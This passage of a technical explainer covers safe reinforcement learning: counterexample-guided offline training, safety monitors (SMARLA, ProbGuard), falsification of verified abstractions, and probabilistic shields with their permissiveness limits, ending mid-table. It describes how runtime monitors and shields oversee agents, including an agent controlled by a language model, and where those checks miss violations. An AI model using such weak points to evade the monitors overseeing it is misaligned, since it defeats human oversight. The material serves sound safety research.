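The edges of the unsafe boxes also divide the safe part of the space into boxes, and each box becomes an abstract state. The program estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent has taken an action 40 times in box C and landed in box C′ 10 of those times, the estimated probability is 0.25. Ji and Filieri call the result a safety-relevant abstraction MDP. They use the raw frequencies, without the confidence intervals that a guarantee about the estimates would need.

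These estimates are weighted averages over the states in a box, and the weights depend on where the agent has been. Such an average can hide a state in which an action is certain to fail, as in the earlier example of the robot on a table.

Each new failure can split the space further, so the program also merges boxes. Two adjacent abstract states C and C′ with the same label can merge if, for every action a,

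| P(C, a, unsafe) − P(C′, a, unsafe) | ≤ ε,

where P(C, a, unsafe) is the estimated probability that a leads from C into any unsafe box. The program repeats this on the merged states until no pair qualifies. With ε = 0.01, two boxes in the middle of an open floor merge because no action leads from either of them into a hole. A box from which "right" ends in a hole 30% of the time stays separate from a neighbour where the risk is zero.

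The model therefore keeps fine detail near known dangers and becomes coarse elsewhere. It also loses some information about distance because the comparison covers only one step ahead, so a box two moves from a hole may merge with boxes ten moves away.

### Finding the smallest part that breaks the threshold

A single path to an unsafe state is enough for a counterexample when safety means never reaching one. If the requirement instead limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state to at most λ, one path may be too unlikely to violate it. The counterexample is then a part of the model in which the total probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds λ, and Ji and Filieri look for the smallest such part.

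Suppose a merged model has a starting region A, a second region B, a goal and two unsafe boxes. Suppose also that each action moves the robot until it leaves its current region, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Region | Action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | B (0.5) or goal (0.5) |
| A | Up | Upper box (0.1) or goal (0.9) |
| B | Down | Lower box (0.6) or goal (0.4) |
| B | Up | Goal (1.0) |

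Let λ be 0.2. A robot that goes up from A fails with probability 0.1, which the requirement allows. A robot that goes right from A and down from B fails with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is too high. The smallest counterexample has two transitions, from A to B and from B to the lower box. It leaves out the upper box, even though the robot has failed there.

In general, the program finds the counterexample by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x(t) is 1 if transition t belongs to the counterexample and 0 otherwise, and p(C) is the probability of reaching an unsafe box from C through the chosen transitions. The program has to

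minimise Σ w(t) · x(t) − ½ w₀ · p(start)

under these main conditions:

- p(start) > λ.
- p(C) = 1 for every unsafe box C.
- Each safe region has at most one chosen action, and p(C) = 0 if it has none.
- Otherwise, p(C) is at most the sum of P(C, a, C′) · p(C′) over the chosen transitions from C under its chosen action a.

Further conditions rule out loops that never reach an unsafe box. The second term in the objective steers the solver towards violations that the agent is more likely to commit, because the weight w(t) is lower for actions with higher Q-values.

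These weights matter because the requirement, taken literally, applies to every policy. Once the agent has found a hole, there will usually be some policy that enters it with high probability, even if the agent has learned to avoid it. Ji and Filieri therefore use the agent's actual failure rate to determine when to start an offline phase, and use the abstract model only to choose what the agent practises.

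A model can contain several counterexamples. To find another, the program excludes one or more of the choices it has already used and solves the problem again. In the experiments, it generated an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples per offline phase, depending on the environment. The mean solving time ranged from 0.08 to 3.87 seconds on a laptop.

### Practising offline

The program uses each counterexample as a small simulator. Each simulated run begins at the starting state and follows the counterexample's actions, drawing each next abstract state according to the counterexample's transition probabilities. For every abstract step, the program picks a matching transition from its log of real experience and passes it to the learning algorithm. If the run reaches an unsafe box, the agent receives a penalty. If the log contains no matching transition, the program discards the run.

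In the example, suppose that in B the agent values "down" at 0.8 and "up" at 0.5, and that the penalty is −1. With learning rate α, one simulated fall changes the value of "down" to

(1 − α) · 0.8 + α · (−1).

For α = 0.9 this is −0.82, so the agent prefers "up" after one fall. For α = 0.1 the value drops to 0.62 after the first fall and to 0.458 after the second. The value of "right" in A also decreases, but only because the best action in B is now worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. This is reasonable, since entering B is harmless if the robot then goes up.

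Each transition in these runs is real, but a whole run may be spurious, because one transition can end at a different point in a box from where the next begins. The agent may then learn to avoid a sequence that could never happen.

After practising, the agent returns to the real environment with its new values. It can still choose any action, unlike an agent under a shield. The program restarts its test of the failure rate because the agent behaved differently in the earlier episodes.

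### How much safer was training?

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four environments, in each of which the agent chose among four directions:

- **DiscreteGrid:** The agent had to visit two kinds of goal in a fixed order, and each move had a 15% chance of going in a random direction.
- **FrozenLake8x8:** The agent crossed slippery ice with holes. It moved in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slid to one side.
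- **HybridGrid:** This had the layout of DiscreteGrid but continuous positions and moves of random length.
- **MarsRover:** The agent drove across a map of part of Mars, where boxes could not exactly match the shapes of the unsafe regions.

The baselines were Q-learning in the two discrete environments and DQN in the two continuous ones. In the discrete environments, Ji and Filieri also ran LCRL, an earlier method that adjusts the reward to discourage violations of a logical requirement. The table gives averages over ten runs.

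| Environment | Concrete states | Abstract states | Q-learning or DQN | LCRL | With counterexamples | Target, 1 − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 64 | 50 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.65 |
| HybridGrid | Infinite | 41 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 | 0.80 |
| MarsRover | Infinite | 149 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 | 0.80 |

The last four columns give safety rates, the shares of episodes without a violation. Counterexamples raised the rate in every case, but every rate is below its target. These figures appear to be averages over the whole of training, including early episodes when the agent had learned nothing yet, so the final policies may be safer. In DiscreteGrid, Ji and Filieri report that the rate rose above the target during training and that the agent needed no offline practice after the first 1,000 episodes. The earlier failures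 would still have happened on a physical robot. In FrozenLake8x8, more than half of the episodes ended in a hole when averaged this way.

The paper's abstract reports an average reduction in safety violations of 40.3%, but its introduction describes the same figure as an increase in the safety rate. The table supports the introduction's description.

| Environment | Rise in safety rate | Fall in violation rate |
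|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 91.3% | 38.9% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| HybridGrid | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| MarsRover | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| Mean | 40.3% | 28.7% |

Violations therefore fell by about 29% on average. DiscreteGrid has a large effect on the mean rise in the safety rate because its rate nearly doubled from a low baseline, going from 0.299 to 0.572. The paper's second headline figure, a 29.1% improvement over LCRL, is also a mean rise in the safety rate. Measured by violations, the improvement is 18.6%.

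The agent with counterexamples was safer, with little loss of reward. It earned at least as much as the baselines in three environments. In MarsRover it earned 0.86, compared with 0.947 for DQN.

In FrozenLake8x8, Ji and Filieri also changed the penalty from −0.1 to −1 and the number of simulated episodes from 20 to 100, and the safety rate stayed between 40.4% and 45.8%. Raising the Bayes factor to 10, so that practice began only on much stronger evidence of danger, lowered the rate to between 36.8% and 39.6%. Plain Q-learning had reached 33.9%. With a very low factor, an agent may practise so often that it stays in regions already known to be safe and never reaches its goal.

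### The two convergence results

Ji and Filieri's first proposition states that the error from treating safe states as unsafe can eventually be brought below any chosen bound with any chosen confidence. The proof uses a theorem from learning theory that gives a number of samples sufficient to learn a shape. For three boxes in a plane, an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, that number is about 43,000 (using base-2 logarithms in the formula), though Ji and Filieri expect far fewer to be needed in practice.

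The minimum box size limits this result. A safe passage narrower than d between two unsafe regions may stay marked as unsafe however often the agent crosses it. If the best route goes through the passage, practice will make the agent less likely to take it. Ji and Filieri suggest smaller boxes or more flexible shapes, but either change makes the computation harder.

The second proposition is that if some policy with the highest possible reward also meets the safety requirement, learning eventually converges to such a policy. Offline practice lowers the values of some actions but never rules any action out, so the agent keeps trying them all. Once it settles on such a policy, violations become rare enough that practice stops, apart from occasional false triggers, and the agent learns by ordinary Q-learning.

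The condition excludes a common case, in which the safest routes are slower and every policy with the highest reward is too dangerous. The values may then oscillate, as practice pushes them down and real experience pushes them up again. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the agent would still converge to the dangerous policy in the long run, though it might fail less often before then. The argument also depends on the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which covers finite tables but not the neural networks used in HybridGrid and MarsRover.

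### Why the agent has to fail first

Neither proposition bounds the number of failures. Ji and Filieri show that every reachable unsafe state will eventually be inside an unsafe box, but their proof relies on the agent visiting every such state. In practice, one box can cover many unsafe states that the agent has not visited, as with (6, 1) in the drawing, so the agent doesn't have to fail in each one. It still has to fail at least once in every separate danger zone.

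The soundness guarantee therefore covers only the unsafe states the agent has already visited. The unsafe boxes overapproximate this set, but they may not cover parts of the true unsafe region that the agent has not reached. If a search of the model finds no path to an unsafe box, that does not prove the real system is safe. Before the first failure, for example, the model contains no unsafe states, so every policy looks safe.

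An agent with no prior information probably cannot avoid every failure. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) concludes the same about exploration in general, and gives the agent a learned estimate of how many steps separate each state from an unsafe one. In one test, a DQN agent without distance information learned similarly low values for all states and moved back and forth between two of them to avoid failing. An agent given the true distances explored more widely. A yes-or-no record of failures does not directly provide these distances.

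An agent can detect danger before its first failure by using a measurement that changes gradually. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) assumes that at every step the agent receives a number that varies continuously with the state and becomes positive only at a failure. A strongly negative value then suggests that nearby unvisited states are also safe. A distance sensor on a car could provide such a number, but a sensor that only registers collisions could not.

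Another approach is to treat unknown states as unsafe until there is evidence that they are safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts from a set of known safe states and adds a new state only if it appears safe and the agent can safely reach it from the current set and safely return. On the floor in the drawing, such an agent would not enter (4, 2) without evidence from neighbouring states. This approach requires someone to supply the first safe states, and the agent must be able to infer a state's safety from measurements elsewhere.

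An agent can also use what it has recorded to block actions instead of penalising them. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns an automaton from the agent's past runs and computes a shield from it, without a model supplied in advance. The method assumes that the same actions by the agent and its environment always have the same result, so it does not cover random outcomes such as slipping on ice. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows random outcomes. It estimates an MDP while the agent explores and computes the shield from the estimate. It assumes that the agent can simulate the true environment from its initial state, and early failures that happen in simulation use up only computing time.

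### Predicting failures from abstract states

A record of failures can also serve as the basis for a monitor, which watches a trained agent and raises an alarm when a violation seems likely. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built one from the agent's own Q-values. Two states s₁ and s₂ share an abstract state if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d is here the width of a bucket of values. With d = 0.2, a state whose two actions have values of 0.31 and 0.55 falls into buckets 2 and 3. So does a state with values of 0.38 and 0.42, and the monitor treats the two as the same.

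To train the monitor, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the trained agent for thousands of episodes and recorded which abstract states occurred in each one and whether it ended in a violation. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of a violation from the abstract states visited so far. The monitor puts an interval around this estimate and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%. The interval's width is based on how much the trees' predictions vary, divided by the square root of the number of trees, so adding trees can narrow it without any new data about the agent.

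Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. A violation meant that the cart moved too far from the centre in Cart-Pole, that the car crossed the left border in Mountain-Car, and that there was a collision in Highway Driving.

| Task | Abstract states | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
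| Mountain-Car | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway Driving | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The first two results are excellent, but in the highway task the monitor missed nearly a third of the collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. Its alarms also left only about three decisions in which to react. Recording how often each abstract state occurred, instead of only whether it occurred, made the classifier more accurate later in the episodes but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

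Grouping states by their Q-values may be a weakness of the monitor. Q-values measure expected reward, and states with similar rewards can differ in safety, as the first section explained. The monitor can detect danger only to the extent that it affects the agent's Q-values. If the agent wrongly assigns high Q-values to a dangerous state, the monitor may put that state in the same bucket as safe ones.

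The monitor must also be trained on past failures. Its training data contained 215 unsafe episodes for Cart-Pole, 279 for Mountain-Car and 222 for Highway Driving. When it encounters an abstract state that never occurred in training, it can either stop the agent or ignore the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such states because they were rare in the experiments and the predictions remained accurate without them. Ignoring them has the same weakness as treating unvisited squares as safe, because an unfamiliar situation adds nothing to the estimated risk.

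### Searching for the failures missing from the log

Later work has tried to find dangers that the recorded runs leave out. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, group the states from logged runs of a trained agent into a graph and check it with Storm, a program for verifying probabilistic models. If Storm finds no violation, the agent may still be unsafe, so they start new simulated runs from the riskiest known states and alter states that resemble the log too closely, to push the search into less familiar regions.

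Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each environment. The guided search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a second navigation task. Le and colleagues then added a component that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm found no violations after this change, but the guided search still found 63 and 57. Checking an abstraction built from logs can therefore find no violations when many remain.

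The counts need some caution because the search records a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, rather than when the agent crashes. The search may also alter a state into one the agent could never reach. Le and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of missing a violation, but they assume that every unsafe run appears in the graph, begins in a state already flagged as risky, or is detected by their measure of unfamiliarity. This assumption is hard to check in an environment with unknown dangers.

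Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, deal with gaps in the log by giving unseen transitions a small probability. Their monitor describes each state by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. If the log contains nᵢ transitions from abstract state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to j, the estimated probability is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

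where kᵢ is the number of successors that experts consider possible. Suppose the log contains 20 transitions from a state with four possible successors, one of which is a fire that has never occurred. The raw frequency of a fire is 0, but this formula gives 1/24, or about 4%. After 2,000 transitions without a fire, the estimate is about 0.05%. The monitor is therefore cautious about unfamiliar situations at first and becomes less so as evidence accumulates, but experts have to list the possible dangers in advance.

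At each step, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current abstract state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. For a household agent controlled by a language model, adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it had completed without the monitor. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

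Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car, with 30 recorded runs for each scenario. It gave a warning before every violation. At the most lenient threshold, warnings came an average of 15.84 seconds ahead in one scenario but only 0.01 seconds ahead in another. A stricter threshold raised the second average to 15.15 seconds.

The method includes a formula for how many transitions the log needs for reliable estimates. In the driving task, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow by a factor of 10⁷ to 10⁸ when the monitor looks far ahead. The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of this factor, so no realistic log would be large enough. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore returned to raw frequencies for driving and accepted a weaker guarantee, but 30 runs are too few to certify that guarantee either. With raw frequencies,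 a transition that never occurred in those runs again has an estimated probability of zero.

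## What can be guaranteed when harm can only be made unlikely?

Because the safety game ignores probabilities, its shield treats an action with a one-in-a-million risk of a fall the same as one that makes a fall certain. If every action carries some risk, no shield exists. Even where a safe strategy exists, the shield may leave the agent very little freedom. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where a shield of this kind, which they call classical, allowed only 2% of a trained agent's choices.

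The usual alternative is to set a safety threshold λ and call a policy π safe if

Pr(π ever reaches an unsafe state from the starting state) ≤ λ.

This probability covers the whole run, however long it lasts, and it depends on what the policy would do in every situation that might arise. It is a special case of the expected-cost bound used by AlwaysSafe, with a cost of 1 for the first visit to an unsafe state and no other costs.

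### The least achievable risk

Before choosing λ, an engineer needs to know how low the risk can go. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s under any policy. Then β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

This equation can have several solutions. For example, if the agent can wait forever in a safe state s, waiting only requires β(s) = β(s), which any number satisfies. The smallest solution is the right one, because waiting in s does no harm.

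Value iteration finds it by starting with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applying the equation repeatedly. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The four states are the start, a patch of ice, the goal and the hole, and the robot stays at the goal once it arrives.

| State | Action | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Path | Ice (0.5) or goal (0.5) |
| Start | Ledge | Hole (0.15) or goal (0.85) |
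| Ice | Creep | Hole (0.1), ice (0.5) or goal (0.4) |
| Ice | Run | Hole (0.3) or goal (0.7) |

In the first round, creeping has a risk of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1 and running has a risk of 0.3, so the estimate for the ice becomes 0.1. In the second round, creeping has a risk of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, because the robot may still be on the ice after one step. The estimates approach 0.2 for the ice and 0.1 for the start.

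After any finite number of rounds, these estimates are either too low or exact. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. They use interval iteration, which runs a second calculation from above. In the example, this calculation starts with 1 everywhere except at the goal.

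| Round | Start, from below | Start, from above | Ice, from below | Ice, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.0875 | 0.1125 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After four rounds, someone who looked only at the lower estimate would think that a threshold of 0.09 was achievable, though no policy meets it. The upper estimate proves that a threshold of 0.1125 is achievable. (In larger models, the calculation from above can get stuck at 1 in places where the agent can circle for ever, so interval iteration has to treat these places separately.)

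### Why judging actions one at a time is not enough

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used these risks to build the δ-shield. It compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Let β(s, a) be the risk if the agent takes action a in s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

δ · β(s, a) ≤ β(s).

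With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any. At the start of the robot example, the path has a risk of 0.1 and the ledge 0.15, so the shield allows the ledge if δ is at most 2/3. The shield always allows the agent at least one action.

The weakness is the assumption that the agent "then acts as safely as possible", which it may not do. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a route in three stretches. On each of the first two, the agent can take a safe path or a shortcut that fails with probability 0.1. On the third, the agent has no choice of path and again fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the threshold is 0.2.

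| First stretch | Second stretch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe way | Safe way | 0.1 |
| Shortcut | Safe way | 0.19 |
| Safe way | Shortcut | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.271 |

The agent can take one shortcut without exceeding the risk threshold of 0.2, but not two. At each of the two decisions, the remaining risk is 0.1 for the safe way and 0.19 for the shortcut. A δ-shield with δ up to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, allows both shortcuts, so the total risk can exceed the threshold. With a higher δ it allows neither, so no value of δ allows exactly one. Comparing each action's remaining risk with the threshold would also allow both shortcuts, since 0.19 is below 0.2 each time. The excess grows with the length of the route. With ten optional shortcuts, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow all of them, for a total risk of 0.69.

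Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could lead to a violation with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst that could follow instead of the best, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

Their shield helped in practice. In a version of Pac-Man, they learned the ghosts' behaviour from small mazes and left the food out of the safety model. Omitting the food reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of eventually being caught is often 1 and partly because errors in the learned model accumulate. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, since ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded, but the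 shield raised its average score from −129 to 340.

Tools still assess actions one at a time. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in a grid world with a slippery cliff, using risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which made the agents keep a minimum distance from the lava. These thresholds limit the risk of each action in each state, so they don't by themselves limit the risk of a whole run to 1% or 0.1%.

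### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield could solve the problem of the three stretches by keeping a record of earlier shortcuts, but Heck and colleagues proved that even unlimited memory is not enough in general.

They define a shield as a function that takes two inputs, the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. A choice can be a single action or a probability for each action, and the history includes the earlier choices as well as the states and actions. The function does not receive the agent's policy, so it has no information about what the agent would have done had events gone differently. They then ask for two properties:

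- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent has, the shielded policy is safe.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes it.

Classical shields have both properties when λ = 0. The theorem is that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP without loops has no shield with both properties.

For λ = 0.5, the MDP begins with a fair coin toss that sends the agent to a left room or a right room. In each room the agent can *stop*, which ends the run safely, or *go*, which always leads to the unsafe state.

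| Left room | Right room | Risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | Yes |
| Go | Stop | 0.5 | Yes |
| Stop | Go | 0.5 | Yes |
| Go | Go | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield had both properties, and consider an agent that chooses "go" in both rooms. This policy is unsafe, so the shield must change the agent's choice in at least one room. If it changes "go" in the left room, it must also change it for an agent that chooses "go" on the left and "stop" on the right, because the history and the proposed choice are the same. That second agent's policy is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If the shield instead changes "go" in the right room, the same argument applies to an agent that chooses "stop" on the left and "go" on the right. Therefore no shield can have both properties.

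Changing the first step extends the proof to any other threshold λ. Let x be the smaller of λ/2 and (1 − λ)/2. The agent now enters each room with probability x, reaches the unsafe state immediately with probability λ − x, and otherwise ends safely. Going in one room brings the total risk to exactly λ, and going in both brings it to λ + x.

A probability threshold applies to the whole tree of possible runs, but a shield has information about only one path through it. This doesn't matter when λ = 0, because a dangerous choice on any path that can occur makes the policy unsafe, whatever the policy does on other paths.

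### What to assume about the other paths

A shield therefore needs some assumption about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues first consider the two extremes.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other paths. It adds up the extra risk of each choice compared with the safest one, weighted by the probability of getting that far. The agent can choose freely as long as this sum stays within an allowance of λ − β(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If a choice would exceed the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the three-stretch example, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it and the total risk is 0.19.

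The pessimistic shield assumes the highest possible risk on the other paths. It adds up how much safer each choice was than the most dangerous one, and lets the agent choose freely only once the sum reaches the difference between the highest possible risk and λ. Here the sum must reach 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The first shortcut would add nothing, so the shield blocks it. The safe way adds 0.081, so the agent may then take the second shortcut.

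Both shields keep the agent below the threshold on this route, where the only alternative paths end in failure. They differ in the two rooms. The optimistic shield allows "go" in both the left and right rooms, because doing so adds only 0.5 to the risk each time, but an agent that chooses "go" in both fails every time. The pessimistic shield blocks "go" in both rooms, although allowing it in one would be acceptable.

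In general, the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Each path it allows is consistent with some safe policy, but there may be no single safe policy consistent with all of them. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may block a choice whenever the choices on the current path are consistent with some unsafe policy. δ-shields do not always meet even these weaker standards.

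### Saturated shields

Some shields between the extremes are strongly safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call them saturated. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows "go" only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Intermediate saturated shields let the agent choose "go" with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

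A saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and each excludes different safe policies. The designer has to decide which policies the agent is likely to need. Heck and colleagues base this decision on a log of the agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the log and add each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows is still within the threshold. The order matters because accepting "go" on the left first rules out "go" on the right later.

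The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. An agent that reached the left room would immediately be allowed to go on, because the current shield still blocked the right room. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have been allowed to go on in the right room for the same reason. The agent's policy would therefore run unchanged whichever way the coin landed, with a risk of 1.

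### What the saturated approach gains in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, using models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. They used three agents in each task: a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They built the offline shields from logs of a million steps. The "memoryless" version decides from the current state alone. The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, instead of their ratio.

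The table gives selected results for the greedy agent. Each entry for a shield shows the risk, followed by the share of choices allowed.

| Task | λ | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Offline, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
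| Smaller drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Larger drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

The offline shield used almost the whole risk allowance, which gave the agent more freedom to choose its actions. The δ-shield often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield. In the larger drone task, the δ-shield allowed more than the offline shield and still stayed under the threshold, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The original δ-shield, which uses the ratio, was no better than a classical shield on any of these tasks, because the lowest possible risk was zero and δ times a positive risk is at most zero only when δ = 0. The pessimistic shield also allowed about as little as the classical one.

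Agents using the optimistic shield often exceeded the threshold. In the larger drone task with λ = 0.2, the greedy agent failed with probability 0.586. The optimistic shield's figures may even be too low, because they come from simulations of 50-step episodes, whereas the figures in the table come from exact model checking. In power management, the shield allowed practically every choice, yet the measured risk was about 0.16, compared with 0.479 for the same agent without a shield. This is probably because many failures occur after step 50.

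Building a shield from histories takes a lot of data. In most cases the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps, but it gained little for the random agent in the smaller drone task. With λ = 0.2, it allowed 72% of that agent's choices, no more than the classical shield, while the memoryless version allowed 81%. A random agent probably repeats few of its histories, so a permission tied to one history seldom applies again. The online version was usually only slightly less permissive than the offline one. It handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for a classical shield. None of the new shields added more than 500 megabytes of memory.

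### Letting the agent allocate the risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had already taken a different approach in 2025, in which the agent decides in advance where to spend the permitted risk. They add a number q to the state, the violation budget, which limits the probability of failure from that point on. It starts at λ. At each step, the agent chooses a probability v(a) for each action and a budget q(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

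- Σ v(a) · P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, with the sum over all actions and next states.
- β(s′) ≤ q(s′) ≤ 1 for every next state s′.

The first condition prevents the agent from planning to exceed its budget. The second gives every state enough budget for the safest possible continuation, so the agent always has a permitted choice.

These rules keep the total risk within λ. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the agent must give it a budget of 1. If each run stops when it reaches an unsafe state, the average budget over all runs starts at λ and never increases. Each failed run contributes 1 to this average and every other run contributes at least 0, so after any number of steps the share of failed runs is at most the average budget, and hence at most λ.

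In the two-room example, the agent has a budget of 0.5 before the coin toss. If it assigns q(L) to the left room and q(R) to the right, the first condition becomes

0.5 · q(L) + 0.5 · q(R) ≤ 0.5, or q(L) + q(R) ≤ 1.

"Go" leads to the unsafe state, so the agent needs a budget of 1 to choose it with certainty. To go with certainty in the left room, the agent assigns 1 to that room and 0 to the right room, and it does the reverse to go with certainty in the right room. It can also assign 0.5 to each room and go with probability 0.5 in either. Going with certainty in both rooms would require a total budget of 2, so the shield rules it out.

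The same method allows any safe policy. The agent assigns to each next state the probability that the policy will fail from there. The average of these probabilities is the policy's present risk, so the first condition holds exactly. None of them can be below the least achievable risk, so the second holds too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this construction to prove that the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best safe policy without it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models learned from data and describes the allocation as an auxiliary action that the agent takes alongside its ordinary one.

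### Is this an exception to the theorem?

The budget method's shield is safe and admits every safe policy. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can do both, but their theorem does not apply here because this shield receives information that their definition excludes. Their proof depends on two agents that behave identically up to the left room, one of which would stop on the right and one of which would go. Under the budget method, these agents have to declare different budgets before the coin toss, so they no longer behave identically. When the agent enters the left room, its budget there reflects what it gave up on the right.

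To test this explanation, suppose the designer fixes the allocation at p for the left room and 1 − p for the right, whatever the agent intends. The shield then depends only on the history and the proposed action, as in the theorem. It allows "go" with probability at most p on the left and 1 − p on the right, and varying p gives exactly the family of saturated shields described above. Each is safe but again blocks some safe policies. The extra permissiveness therefore comes from the agent's declaration.

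The agent also has to declare a suitable allocation of its budget. Suppose it stops on the left and goes on the right, but assigns its whole budget to the left. These actions would form a safe policy, but the shield will block "go" on the right because no budget is assigned there. The shield still guarantees safety, but poor allocations restrict the agent's actions more than necessary.

The two approaches therefore suit different purposes. Heck and colleagues' shields work with any finished agent, including one not designed for shielding. Putting such an agent under a budget shield without interference would first require computing its risk of failure from every situation it could reach, which requires access to the whole policy. An agent that trains under the budget shield can learn how to allocate the budget along with the task. The budget also gives the agent useful memory, because the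 best safe policy may have to act differently in the same state depending on how much risk it has already taken.

In practice, the shield uses an upper bound on β instead of β itself, which excludes some safe policies. With the four-round bounds in the robot example, the agent would have to reserve a budget of 0.2125 for the ice, although 0.2 would be enough, and the shield could not be built for λ = 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as the bound approaches β, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below λ.

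### Training with a violation budget

They tested the method with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. They compared it with unshielded PPO and with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common algorithms that try to learn the constraint.

| Task | States in the safety model | λ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
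| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | More than 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

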